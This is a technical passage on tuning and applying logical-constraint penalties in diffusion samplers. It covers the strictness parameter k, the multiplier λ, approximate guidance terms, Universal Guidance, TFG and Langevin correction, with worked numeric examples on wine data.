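Generators usually train on normalised data, in which each column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while users write formulas in the original units. If y = f(x) is the normalised sample, the correct penalty is c_y(y) = c_x(f⁻¹(y)), which converts the sample back before evaluating the formula. Suppose alcohol has mean 10.5 and standard deviation 1.2. Then "alcohol ≥ 11" becomes 10.5 + 1.2y ≥ 11, or y ≥ 0.42 approximately. Applying the formula directly to y would require an alcohol value at least 11 standard deviations above the mean.

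The conversion also rescales the gradient, since the chain rule multiplies each slope by the column's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 for residual sugar and 0.12 for citric acid. At k = 30, a violated sugar atom has a slope of 150 in normalised coordinates, and a violated citric acid atom has a slope of 3.6. A single k in the original units therefore enforces the two conditions with very different strengths.

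Inside an OR, the choice of units can affect which repair the sampler attempts. The wine with a sugar content of 2 and citric acid of 0.3 violates the last clause of the wine formula, and could satisfy it by gaining either 3 units of sugar or 0.2 units of citric acid. In the original units, the penalties are about −90 for sugar and −6 for citric acid, so nearly all of the push is toward more citric acid. Measured in standard deviations, the shortfalls are 0.6 for sugar and about 1.7 for citric acid. With k = 30 per standard deviation, the penalties become −18 and −50, and nearly all of the push is toward more sugar. Both versions approach the same hard formula as k grows. Dividing each margin by its column's standard deviation is the better default, because it measures distance relative to how much real wines vary.

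## Setting how strictly the formula is enforced

The examples so far mostly used k = 30, a value that Scassola and colleagues chose for several experiments, but the logic does not require it. They also describe a constant λ that multiplies the finished penalty, so that each sample gets the weight e^(λc(x)). Raising either k or λ penalizes violations more heavily. The two are interchangeable far from the threshold but have different effects near it, and only raising k approaches the hard constraint.

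### Hardness and the multiplier

For a single inequality with margin m, the weight under both controls is

e^(λc) = (1 + e^(−km))^(−λ)

With λ = 1, a sample exactly on the threshold (m = 0) keeps half its weight at every k. The weight rises from 5% to 95% over a range of margins about 6/k wide, or 0.2 at k = 30. As k grows, this range shrinks toward zero and the soft target approaches the hard one.

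The slope of λc with respect to the margin is λk/(1 + e^(km)). It never exceeds λk, and at the threshold it is half of that. A badly violated inequality therefore gets the same push from k = 3 and λ = 10 as from k = 30 and λ = 1. The weights near the threshold are another matter:

| Margin | k = 30, λ = 1 | k = 3, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.047 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.004 |
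| 1 | 1.000 | 0.615 |

Wines at 11.1 and 12 satisfy "alcohol ≥ 11" equally well. The settings in the middle column weight them almost equally, but those in the right-hand column favour the stronger wine by a factor of about 157. If λ keeps growing while k stays fixed, the target concentrates where c is highest, and the sampler eventually produces the strongest wines the generator can make.

A large λ also distorts alternatives joined by an OR. Setting λ = 3 lowers the weight of an exactly satisfied equality inside an OR from 1/4 to 1/64. A penalty that is exactly zero wherever the formula holds avoids these problems. The simplified inequality, which doesn't push samples that already comply, is one example. For such a penalty, changing k has the same effect as changing λ. For log-probabilistic logic, it is better to leave λ at 1 and control strictness through k.

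### How much violation the soft target permits

A short calculation shows how much probability the soft target leaves on near misses. Suppose the generator's samples follow a standard normal distribution with density φ, and the rule is x ≥ 0. A sample at distance u below zero keeps the weight 1/(1 + e^(ku)). For large k only small distances matter, and there the density is close to φ(0) ≈ 0.399. The total weight of the violating samples is then

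φ(0) · ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + e^(ku)) = φ(0) · ln 2/k ≈ 0.277/k

The weights at x and −x add up to 1, so the total weight of all samples is exactly one half. Dividing the weight of the violating samples by this total gives a violating share of about 0.55/k, or 1.8% at k = 30.

For the rare rule x ≥ 3, the density at the threshold falls to 0.00443, but the probability of satisfying the rule falls further, to 0.00135. The same calculation gives 0.00443 × 0.693/(30 × 0.00135), or 7.6%. The exact integral gives 8.4%, because the density rises as one moves from the threshold into the forbidden side. In general,

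violating share ≈ (ln 2/k) × (density at the threshold)/(probability of satisfying the rule)

Keeping violations to 1% requires a k of about 55 for x ≥ 0 and about 230 for x ≥ 3. Rarer conditions therefore need a larger k, at least when the distribution's tail falls off as fast as a normal distribution's. With an exponential tail, the ratio of the density at the threshold to the probability of exceeding it is the same for every threshold, so a rarer condition doesn't need a larger k.

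Duan, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation*, reached a similar conclusion for statistical models with constrained parameters. Their upper bound on the error from softening a constraint is inversely proportional to the square of the probability that the unconstrained model gives to the permitted region.

When the formula limits a variable to a narrow band, some samples fall outside it on either side. If the density is roughly flat across a band of width w, the share of samples that violate the constraint is about 2 ln 2/(kw), which is 4.6% for "fixed acidity between 5 and 6" at k = 30.

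The units of k can matter even more. Suppose citric acid has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.12, and the only rule is "citric acid ≥ 0.5". If k is 30 in the original units, it equals 3.6 per standard deviation, and nearly half of the soft target violates the rule. If k is 30 per standard deviation, about 5% does.

### The cost of a large k

A steep penalty makes sampling harder. Langevin sampling, which many samplers use for their final corrections, repeats the step x ← x + ε · (score) + √(2ε) · z, where z is fresh noise and ε is the step size. Near the threshold, the penalty's gradient changes at a rate of up to k²/4. If ε exceeds roughly 8/k², a step overshoots the transition zone, and the next may overshoot it in the other direction.

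Doubling k therefore cuts the largest usable step to a quarter of its size. On normalised data, the limit is about 0.009 at k = 30 and 0.002 at k = 60. At those step sizes, a random walk takes about 56 and 225 steps, respectively, to spread by one standard deviation.

Ali, Dong and Wang (2026), in *Penalized Nonreversible Langevin for Constrained Sampling*, describe the same trade-off for penalties based on squared distance. A tighter penalty approximates the constrained distribution better but forces a smaller step, so sampling takes more steps. Gürbüzbalaban, Hu and Zhu (2022), in *Penalized Overdamped and Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms for Constrained Sampling*, proved that their basic method needs at most a number of steps proportional to 1/error¹⁰, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error multiplies this bound by about a thousand, though it is a worst-case bound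 and a particular problem may need far fewer steps. Ali and colleagues add a sideways component to each step that preserves the target distribution. In a two-dimensional example, tuning this component made the bound on the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the stiffness instead of in proportion to it.

Duan and colleagues measured how much a stricter penalty reduces sampling efficiency. They sampled points constrained to a circle and made the penalty ten times stricter, then ten times stricter again. The average violation fell from 0.0009 to 0.000009. But the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information, fell from 751 to 261 and then to 57 per 1,000 iterations. They advise against making constraints tighter than necessary.

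Enforcing the formula more strictly can also reduce the quality of individual samples. When Scassola and colleagues steered a face generator towards symmetric portraits, most results were visibly more symmetric, but they could not make the penalty strong enough for perfect symmetry without spoiling the pictures. Real faces are not perfectly symmetric, so a strong enough penalty overrides what the generator has learned about them.

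For a single threshold, moving the threshold slightly inward can reduce violations with fewer drawbacks than raising k. Suppose the rule is x ≥ 0, the generator is standard normal and k = 30. Using x ≥ 0.1 instead lowers the share of samples below zero from 1.8% to about 0.14% at the same k. However, permitted samples between 0 and 0.1, about 8% of all permitted ones, lose at least half their weight.

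### What hand-picked values show

Scassola and colleagues chose the strength for each task by hand, checking both constraint satisfaction and sample quality. For the squared errors they used on face images, the strength is λ.

| Task | Penalty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wine formula | Logical | k = 30 or 50 |
| Pairs of wines that differ in alcohol | Logical | k = 50 |
| Census formula | Logical | k = 30 |
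| Epidemic with at most 20 infected | Logical | k = 25; population limits k = 1 |
| Epidemic through fixed values | Logical | k = 7; population limits k = 1 |
| Digits that sum to ten | Logical | k = 30 |
| Digit with one half brighter | Logical | k = 80 |
| Symmetric digit | Logical | k = 5 |
| Symmetric face | Squared error | λ = 0.19 |
| Face with a given average colour | Squared error | λ = 800 or 1,000 |
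| Sharpening a blurred face | Squared error | λ = 100 |
| Enlarging a downsampled face | Squared error | λ = 600 |

The values of k span a factor of 80, and those of λ a factor of more than 5,000. Some of this spread probably arises because the rules add up different numbers of terms. The symmetry rule adds a penalty for every pair of mirrored pixels, while the brightness rule is a single inequality and the colour rule involves only three averages. The rules also use different units, with population limits measured in people and brightness in normalised pixel values.

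The desired precision also affects λ. Sharpening a face and enforcing symmetry both involve thousands of pixels, but λ is about 500 times larger for sharpening because a restored photograph should match the blurred one closely.

A value of k that worked for one task is thus a poor guide to another unless the units, the number of atoms and the tolerance are all similar. Even the same formula may need a different value with a new generator. Scassola and colleagues reduced k from 50 to 30 for the same formula when they trained the wine model with a different objective. A large k such as 30 worked for most of their tabular experiments, but they had to tune k separately for most of the image tasks.

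### Trading the penalty against the generator

With the multiplier, the soft target maximises the average of λc minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the generator, just as it did for c alone. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Write q* for the distribution proportional to p(x)e^(λc(x)), and Z for its normalising constant. For any distribution q, substituting the definition of q* gives

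E_q[λc] − KL(q ‖ p) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

The last divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the unique maximum.

In this reading, λ sets how much a gain in satisfaction counts against a loss of closeness to the generator. At λ = 0 the target is the generator itself, and as λ grows without limit, only the size of c matters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that sweeping λ traces the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence. Lu warns that a large λ risks mode collapse, where the samples lose their variety, or reward hacking, where they score well because of flaws in the reward. A classifier atom is open to reward hacking because strong enough steering can produce images that satisfy the classifier without showing the digit. Notation differs between papers. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi,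 2026) places λ in front of the divergence, so a small λ in its formulas means strong steering.

The soft target is a compromise between the generator and the formula, so most of its samples can violate a clause. Take a standard normal generator and the rule x ≥ 3. At the threshold, the learned score pulls x down with strength 3 and the penalty pushes it up with strength k/2, so the soft target peaks inside the permitted region only if k is above 6. At k = 2 it peaks near 1.8, and most samples break the rule.

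Clauses can also conflict. If a formula contains both "alcohol ≥ 11" and "alcohol ≤ 10", no wine satisfies it, so the hard target does not exist, but the soft target does. Between 10 and 11, raising the alcohol level reduces the penalty from the first clause and increases the penalty from the second by the same amount. At k = 30, the total penalty stays close to −30 across this range, and the generator's pre-trained distribution determines where the samples fall.

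Doubling the weight of "alcohol ≥ 11" makes the combined penalty slope upward by about 30 per percentage point. The samples then gather around 11, and the clause with the lower weight has almost no effect. Squared errors with the same weights instead pull the samples toward 10.67, a compromise that violates both clauses. Weights on logical clauses therefore act more like priorities than proportions. When the clauses are compatible, a weight of 2 is equivalent to repeating the clause, and a separate k is still the cleaner choice.

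A formula for the target does not guarantee an efficient way to sample from it. Moitra and colleagues cite a result about rewards that are a negative square along a single direction, as a squared-error penalty on one linear equation is. No efficient algorithm can sample such targets for every possible generator unless a widely doubted statement in complexity theory is true. This is a worst-case result, and successful restorations of blurred faces show that practical cases can be easier.

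### Automatic tuning

Much recent work on choosing guidance strength concerns classifier-free guidance, where a scale w sets how far to move from an unconditional prediction toward or past a conditional one. Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, call existing schedules for w largely heuristic. They treat scheduling as a control problem in which w can depend on the noise level, the current sample and the class.

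*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) optimises one value for each sampling step in about 15 minutes on a single GPU, then keeps the schedule fixed. However, a fixed schedule may not transfer well. In *TRACE* (2026), a paper on applying artistic styles to images, the ranking of constant, linear and cosine schedules changed substantially from style to style.

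*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for choosing w that needs no tuning. A denoiser predicts averages, so its predictions vary less than real data. The rule picks the w at which the guided predictions match the variance of the data. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 it gives 7.44, compared with the published value of 7.5, and it comes close to the hand-picked scales of ten other models.

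This rule cannot set k, because a constraint is supposed to change the variance. For instance, imposing x ≥ 0 on a standard normal lowers its variance from 1 to 0.36. But the experiments of Backour and colleagues suggest that tuning to a single quality metric can lead to the wrong strength. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, two common metrics were best at scales of 1.6 and 2.4, while raters in an informal study preferred images made at 4.14, the scale chosen by the rule.

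Methods that adjust the strength according to measured violations suit logical penalties better. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each constraint its own multiplier. After every denoising step, the method evaluates the constraints on the clean estimates of a whole batch, raises the multipliers of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints met with room to spare. Freezing the multipliers at their final or average values increased total violation.

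This method requires a score network trained to accept the multipliers as inputs, so an ordinary pre-trained generator cannot be used. The constraints also hold only on average, so one wine at 13% alcohol can make up for another at 9%. That suits the wireless networks that Hadou and colleagues study, where users take turns, but not a formula that every sample should satisfy. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) avoids the retraining for models that generate sequences of discrete symbols. Its method adjusts the symbols' log-probabilities directly and tracks how far the constraint has been met during generation.

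### A tuning procedure

A logical formula is easier to tune than a text prompt or an artistic style because a program can check every finished sample. Calculating the permitted violation gives a starting value for k, which a few trial runs can refine.

1. Divide each margin by its column's standard deviation and choose a tolerated share of violations, such as 1%. If a formula joins several clauses with AND, divide the tolerance among them.

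2. Estimate k from unconstrained samples. Suppose that 3,385 of 10,000 generated wines have at least 11% alcohol and 610 lie within 0.1 of the threshold. The density there is 610/(10,000 × 0.2) = 0.305 per percentage point, and dividing by 0.3385 gives 0.90. A 1% tolerance then requires k ≈ 0.693 × 0.90/0.01 ≈ 62 in the original units, or about 75 per standard deviation if that is 1.2. For a clause in a longer formula, count only samples that satisfy the other clauses.

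3. Start well below the estimate and raise k in stages. Moving from k to a stricter k′ multiplies each sample's weight by e^(c′(x) − c(x)), where c′ is the stricter penalty. The reweighted samples predict the violating share at k′ before anyone runs the sampler again. The prediction is reliable only if many samples still carry substantial weight, which the effective sample size (∑w)²/∑w² measures.

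4. At each stage, record the satisfaction rate alongside a measure of quality, and look at some of the samples. Stop when violations reach the tolerated level. If quality deteriorates first, go back one stage and consider moving the threshold inward or accepting more violations.

5. Compare the measured violations with the share that the soft target permits. If they are much higher, as they were in the wine experiment (about 14% against 8% for exact samples), sampling error is responsible for the excess. Smaller or additional steps are then a better first remedy than a larger k.

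The staged approach has a precedent in statistics. *Sequentially Constrained Monte Carlo* (Golchi and Campbell, 2014) starts from a population of unconstrained samples and tightens the constraint gradually. At each stage, it reweights the population, resamples it if the effective sample size has dropped below half the population size, and then moves the samples with a few random steps. Its soft inequality uses a normal curve instead of the logistic curve used in log-probabilistic logic. The normal curve permits fewer violations at the same hardness, but the slope of its logarithm keeps growing with the size of the violation.

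For rare conditions, the early stages need the most care. Jumping from an unconstrained standard normal to a strict x ≥ 3 reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 14. Going from k = 30 to k = 60 changes few weights because most samples are already clear of the threshold by then.

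## Adding the penalty to a diffusion sampler

The penalty c(x) is defined for finished samples, but nearly all of a diffusion sampler's steps work on noisy ones. A wine with a noisy alcohol reading of 12.5% might finish at 10% or at 12%. If the sampler applied the penalty only when the noise was almost gone, the remaining steps would be too small to move a wine from 9% to 11%. Steering therefore has to start early, which requires a version of the penalty for noisy samples. Bayes' rule gives the correct version, but it usually takes too much computation. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

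### The exact guidance term

Suppose someone already had samples from the soft target pᶜ and added noise to them at level t. With N(x; x₀, t) for the normal density of x around x₀ with variance t, the noisy samples would have the density

pᶜₜ(x) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x₀) e^c(x₀) N(x; x₀, t) dx₀

By Bayes' rule, p(x₀) N(x; x₀, t) equals pₜ(x) times the density of x₀ given the noisy sample x. The integral is therefore an average over the finished samples that could lie behind x:

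pᶜₜ(x) = pₜ(x) · E[e^c(x₀) | xₜ = x] / Z

Taking the logarithm and the gradient removes Z:

∇ log pᶜₜ(x) = s(x, t) + ∇ log E[e^c(x₀) | xₜ = x]

The last term is the exact guidance term. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for any penalty with a finite normalising constant. A sampler that adds this term draws from the soft target if the scores are exact and the steps are very small.

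The exact term has a useful gradient even for a hard formula, because averaging over possible outcomes smooths the jump. In the earlier alcohol example, a noisy reading of 12.5 had a clean estimate of 11.0, and the finished value had an even chance of reaching 11. Raising the reading by 0.1 raises that chance to about 51%. The gradient of the log-probability is about 0.23, which pushes the reading gently upward.

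The average is hard to compute because drawing each possible finished version of x requires running the sampler from x to the end. With 100 steps and 1,000 such draws at each step, a single steered sample would take about 5 million evaluations of the network. Rejection sampling needs about 6,000 for a formula that one wine in sixty satisfies. A general shortcut is unlikely, because *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves a lower bound implying that no fast method can sample correctly for every generator and measurement.

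Lu and colleagues trained a second network to supply the term. They added noise to a batch of clean samples and trained the network to predict, from the noisy versions, each sample's share of the batch's total e^c. With unlimited data and capacity, the gradient of the trained network equals the exact term. Like a classifier trained on noisy samples, the network must be retrained for each new formula.

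### Scaling the penalty's gradient

Scassola and colleagues started from the two noise levels at which the answer is known. At zero noise the guidance term is ∇c(x). At the highest noise level it is practically zero, because the noise has hidden everything about the finished sample. They connected the two ends with a factor g(t):

guided score = s(x, t) + g(t) ∇c(x)

The linear version uses g = 1 − t, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other version is based on the signal-to-noise ratio. For normalised data and noise with variance σ², it is

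g = 1/√(1 + σ²)

This version of g equals 0.71 when the noise has the same variance as the data and 0.1 when the noise variance is 99 times that of the data. Scassola and colleagues recommend trying it first, although they found that the choice of g mattered less than the strength of the constraint.

The method adds little computation to ordinary sampling, because each step still evaluates the score network once and adds only the gradient of a short formula. It also extends easily to constraints on several samples at once, such as a pair of wines. The sampler generates the pair together and updates each wine using its own part of the gradient.

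Its weakness is that it applies the formula to noisy values. The reading of 12.5 already satisfies "alcohol ≥ 11" by 1.5, so at k = 30 the penalty adds almost no push, although the exact term is 0.23. At a reading of 10, the penalty applies nearly its full slope of 30, multiplied by g, even if the wine could easily finish above 11.

### Evaluating the penalty on the clean estimate

Diffusion posterior sampling replaces the noisy values with the denoiser's prediction of the finished sample. Write x̂ for this clean estimate, which depends on x and t. The guidance term becomes

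∇ₓ c(x̂)

where the subscript means that the gradient is with respect to the noisy sample x. The sampler computes x̂, evaluates the penalty on it, and differentiates back through the network. The backward pass roughly doubles the time per step and needs more memory.

This makes ready-made classifiers usable, because x̂ looks more like a clean image than x does. It also uses information that the network has learned about the data. Ye, Lin and colleagues, in *TFG*, show that, for a perfectly trained network, the gradient has a simple form. In the notation used here, it is

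∇ₓ c(x̂) = (1/t) · Cov(x₀ | x) · ∇c(x̂)

The covariance describes which features of the finished sample are still uncertain and how they vary together. If sweeter wines tend to contain less alcohol, a push toward more sugar also lowers alcohol. The g(t) rule changes only the columns in the formula, and the learned score adjusts the others.

The clean-estimate rule moves the average inside the penalty, replacing log E[e^c(x₀)] in the exact term with c(E[x₀]). *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that this substitution is generally exact only when the weight is a linear function of the finished sample. A steep logical penalty is far from linear. For the alcohol reading of 12.5, the clean estimate is exactly at the threshold, where the penalty's slope is 15. The clean estimate moves by 0.25 for each unit of x, so the rule gives a push of 3.75, about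 sixteen times the correct one.

### A case with an exact answer

A one-dimensional example shows where the error comes from. Let the generator be a standard normal distribution and the penalty be c(x) = −15(x − 2)², which pushes samples toward 2. At noise level t = 1, take a noisy sample at x = 0.

For this generator, the possible finished samples are normally distributed with mean x̂ = x/2 and variance 1/2. Averaging the weight e^c over that distribution gives, apart from a constant factor,

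exp(−15(x̂ − 2)²/(1 + 30 · ½)) = exp(−(15/16)(x̂ − 2)²)

The gradient of its logarithm with respect to x is −(30/16)(x̂ − 2) · ½, so the exact term is 1.875 at x̂ = 0.

The clean-estimate rule differentiates −15(x̂ − 2)² directly. The result is −30(x̂ − 2) · ½ = **30**.

The g(t) rule uses the gradient of the penalty at the noisy sample, which is −30(0 − 2) = 60. Multiplying this by g = 1/√2 gives a push of about 42.

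The exact value can be checked another way. Multiplying the generator's density by e^c gives a normal distribution with mean 60/31 and variance 1/31. Adding noise of variance 1 raises the variance to 32/31, so the score at zero is (60/31)/(32/31) = 1.875. The unconstrained score at zero is 0, so the guidance is also 1.875.

Replacing 15 with a general strictness a gives 2a/(1 + a) for the exact term, 2a for the clean-estimate rule and about 2.83a for the g(t) rule:

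| Strictness a | Exact term | Clean estimate | g(t) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 30 | 42 |
| 150 | 1.99 | 300 | 424 |

The exact term cannot exceed 2, because even if the finished sample had to be exactly 2, a noisy value of 0 would be only two standard deviations of noise away from it. Both approximations leave out the uncertainty due to noise, so their error grows in proportion to a.

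Averaging c instead of e^c does not help, because the average penalty is −15[(x̂ − 2)² + ½] and its gradient is again 30. Lu and colleagues found that methods based on the average penalty or the clean estimate fell furthest behind exact guidance at high strictness. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves that the three gradients differ in general.

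Later steps correct some of the early error, so the final samples are less wrong than one would expect from these numbers. For this example, we can calculate the outcome of a full run exactly if the steps are very small. The correct distribution has mean 1.935 and variance 0.032. The clean-estimate rule gives mean 2.000 and variance 0.017, and the g(t) rule gives mean 1.936 and variance 0.016. Both rules come close to the correct mean but produce only about half the correct variance.

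This narrowing occurs because a reverse diffusion step adds less noise than a Langevin step of the same size. Both push the sample by h times the score, but the reverse diffusion step adds noise √h · z and the Langevin step adds √(2h) · z. The smaller noise is correct when the distribution sharpens gradually as t falls. If excessive early guidance sharpens it too soon, the samples settle into roughly the square of the target density, which for a normal distribution has half the variance. These samples may even satisfy the formula more often than exact ones.

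### Averaging over guessed finished samples

A natural repair is to guess several finished samples and average their weights. Loss-guided diffusion draws n guesses from a normal distribution around the clean estimate and uses

∇ₓ log( (1/n) ∑ᵢ e^c(x̂ + r·zᵢ) )

where r sets the spread of the guesses. In the one-dimensional example, r² = 1/2 is exactly right, and a very large n would recover 1.875.

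But n must be very large. Most guesses fall near 0, where the weight is negligible, so the few that land close to 2 determine the average. About 108 guesses give as much information as one draw from the correct weighted distribution. With n = 1, the average push is still 30, because the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the plain penalty.

When Ye and colleagues generated images of a chosen class, accuracy was 65.8% with one guess, 65.2% with two and 64.9% with four. They concluded that the added noise matters more than the precision of the average, because the noise moves the clean estimate around and helps it reach better regions. Four guesses may also be too few to improve the average noticeably.

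*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem for images. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all normally distributed guesses lie on a thin shell around the clean estimate, and each guess is the same blurry image with different static. Real images differ in shapes and edges, so the shell may not contain any of them, and drawing more guesses from it does not help. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) similarly warns that normal approximations can be heavily biased. It adds that an estimate can be close in value and still have a poor gradient, which matters because the sampler uses the gradient to move the sample.

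### Universal Guidance

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, combined the clean-estimate rule with two further procedures. They wanted to steer image generators with ready-made networks for tasks such as face recognition and object detection. At each noise level, their algorithm does the following:

1. The forward step computes the clean estimate and adds s(t) ∇ₓ c(x̂) to the score, with a strength s(t) chosen for the task.
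2. The backward step searches for a change Δ that makes x̂ + Δ satisfy the condition better, using several gradient steps on Δ alone. It then adjusts the score as though the network had predicted x̂ + Δ.
3. The sampler moves to the next lower noise level.
4. Self-recurrence adds enough fresh noise to return to the previous level and repeats the whole procedure a set number of times before continuing.

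Bansal and colleagues added the backward step because forward guidance alone sometimes produced realistic images that matched the condition poorly. Raising s(t) moved images away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could correct them. The backward step does not differentiate through the diffusion network, so each of its gradient steps takes little compute.

In the notation used here, the backward step adds Δ/t to the score. In the one-dimensional example, the search moves x̂ from 0 to 2, so Δ/t = 2, which is close to the exact value of 1.875. But if the search ran to completion at every noise level, every sample would finish at exactly 2. The samples would then have zero variance, while the target has variance 0.032.

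Guided images also often had artefacts, and no choice of s(t) made them both realistic and consistent with the condition. Self-recurrence addresses this separate problem by adding noise and denoising again, which lets the network repair the image while guidance continues. Bansal and colleagues used eight repeats and no backward steps when they steered Stable Diffusion with text through CLIP, a network that scores how well images match text.

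*Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) calculates that its algorithm takes T·R forward steps and T·R·J backward steps, where T is the number of noise levels, R is the number of repeats per level and J is the number of backward gradient steps per repeat. A run with 100 levels, eight repeats and ten backward steps per repeat needs 800 guided evaluations of the diffusion network and 8,000 gradients of the penalty.

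When Scassola and colleagues added forward guidance to the digit-sum task, the generator produced every pair of digits that adds up to ten, where before it had produced only two. The classifier accepted all the pairs, although about 8% of the digits looked invalid. For symmetric digits, about 87.5% of the images were ones. On tabular and epidemic data, the backward step distorted the distribution badly, so the method suits images better than synthetic data.

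### One framework for the training-free methods

Ye and colleagues combined these techniques in one algorithm, Training-Free Guidance (TFG). It has a strength for the gradient with respect to the noisy sample, another for the gradient with respect to the clean estimate, an amount of smoothing, and counts for inner gradient steps and repeats. Setting some of them to zero or one recovers earlier methods:

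| Method | Gradient taken at | Smoothing | Inner gradient steps | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion posterior sampling | Noisy sample | No | No | No |
| Loss-guided diffusion | Noisy sample | Yes | No | No |
| FreeDoM | Noisy sample | No | No | Yes |
| MPGD | Clean estimate | No | One | No |
| Universal Guidance | Both | No | Yes | Yes |

MPGD changes the clean estimate directly and skips the backward pass through the network. Lai and colleagues group the methods similarly, by whether guidance corrects the clean estimate or the noisy sample.

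The best setting of a general framework is at least as good as any setting of its special cases, but users have to search for it. Ye and colleagues split each strength into an overall level and a schedule that rises, falls or stays constant over the run. The schedules ranked the same when other settings changed, so a user can choose the schedule first. Across 16 tasks and 40 targets, the tuned framework improved on existing methods by 8.5% on average.

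Even so, training-free methods did much worse than trained guidance on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Strong guidance produced unnatural images, and weak guidance often missed the class. More repeats improved quality only up to a point. Adding options does not always help. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses Universal Guidance for crystals and leaves out TFG's smoothing because self-recurrence already averages over random noise.

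### Why guidance can lower the penalty and still fail

Shen and colleagues explain training-free guidance as optimisation. Early in a run, each denoising step changes the sample so much that the penalty can rise or fall. At lower noise levels the changes are small, and under standard smoothness assumptions the guidance steps steadily reduce the penalty. In their experiments with an ordinary image classifier, the loss fluctuated at first and then fell sharply.

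The classifier's loss also fell in one failed attempt to generate an indigo bird, although the image did not show the bird. Small changes to the pixels can alter a classifier's output without visibly changing the image, and following the classifier's gradient tends to produce such changes. A classifier trained on noisy images is less vulnerable because noise smooths its output. Shen and colleagues prove that when a bounded loss is averaged over added noise, the slope of the averaged loss has an upper limit inversely proportional to the noise's standard deviation.

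They suggest averaging the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the clean estimate, which makes it harder for the sampler to exploit a single quirk of the classifier, and reducing the step size when the gradient is very large. Both changes improved results for image and motion generation. In logical formulas, the danger of exploiting such quirks is greatest for classifier atoms. "Alcohol ≥ 11" has no hidden quirks, so a wine that satisfies it has the required alcohol content, though its other properties may still be implausible.

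How well guidance works also depends on what the diffusion network predicts. Many networks predict the added noise, and the sampler then calculates the clean estimate from that prediction. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) shows that this calculation multiplies the network's error by the ratio of noise to signal, which is 99 when the sample is 99% noise and 1% signal. At such high noise levels, the learned score is also weakest at pulling samples back toward realistic data, so guidance can easily push them away from it. A network that predicts the clean sample directly avoids multiplying the error, which is a reason to prefer one when several pre-trained generators are available.

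### Optimising the starting noise

Some samplers are deterministic, so the starting noise z fixes the finished sample, x = G(z). The user can then leave the sampler alone and search for a better starting point. A natural objective is

maximise c(G(z)) − ½‖z‖²

The second term keeps z plausible as a draw from the standard normal distribution. Each gradient step runs the whole sampler and differentiates back through it. With 50 denoising steps and 100 gradient steps, one sample takes 5,000 forward evaluations and 5,000 backward ones. *TFG-Flow* (2025) mentions as a drawback that this can be slower than training-free guidance.

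The method always applies the penalty to a finished sample, so it needs no approximation for noisy ones. Drawing z with density proportional to e^(−‖z‖²/2 + c(G(z))) and running the sampler G gives exact samples from the target, whose density is proportional to p(x)e^(c(x)). Optimisation finds only a peak of the density over z. In the one-dimensional example with G(z) = z, every successful search ends at 60/31 ≈ 1.935. This is suitable for producing one good image, but producing a synthetic table would require sampling in noise space, for instance with Langevin steps, each of which requires a complete run of G.

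### Langevin correction at zero noise

The guided score s(x, 0) + ∇c(x) is correct at zero noise, regardless of the approximation the sampler used before. Scassola and colleagues therefore finish with Langevin steps that follow this score. The samples converge to the soft target as the step size ε shrinks and the number of steps grows. In the one-dimensional example, the clean-estimate rule leaves the mean 0.065 too high and the variance at about half its correct value. After 100 Langevin steps with ε = 0.001, the mean is off by about 0.003 and the variance by no more than about 2%.

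Real tasks can need many more steps. Scassola and colleagues used 2,000 to 4,000 for wines, 2,000 to 2,500 for epidemics, 10 to 20 for most of the digit tasks and none for faces. Each step evaluates the network once. If the diffusion run has 100 steps, generating a constrained wine sample with 4,000 correction steps takes about 4,100 evaluations, not far below the 6,000 for rejection sampling. With a 1,000-step run, Langevin correction takes about 5,000 evaluations and rejection sampling takes 60,000. Langevin correction therefore saves the most computation when ordinary sampling is slow or the condition is very rare.

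The correction is only as accurate as the learned score at zero noise, where the score is hard to learn. The standard design divides the network's output by the standard deviation of the noise, so the result grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Scassola and colleagues capped how much this division could enlarge the output, trained with large batches, and sometimes switched to another training objective that gave less noisy results near zero noise.

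The Langevin correction had mixed effects. The error measures how much each column's histogram differs from that of exact samples, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For epidemics, Langevin steps reduced the average error of the g(t) rule from 0.152 to 0.129, but for one of the wine models, they increased it from 0.100 to 0.132. An inaccurate score near zero noise could explain the increase, since long Langevin runs converge to whatever distribution that score describes.

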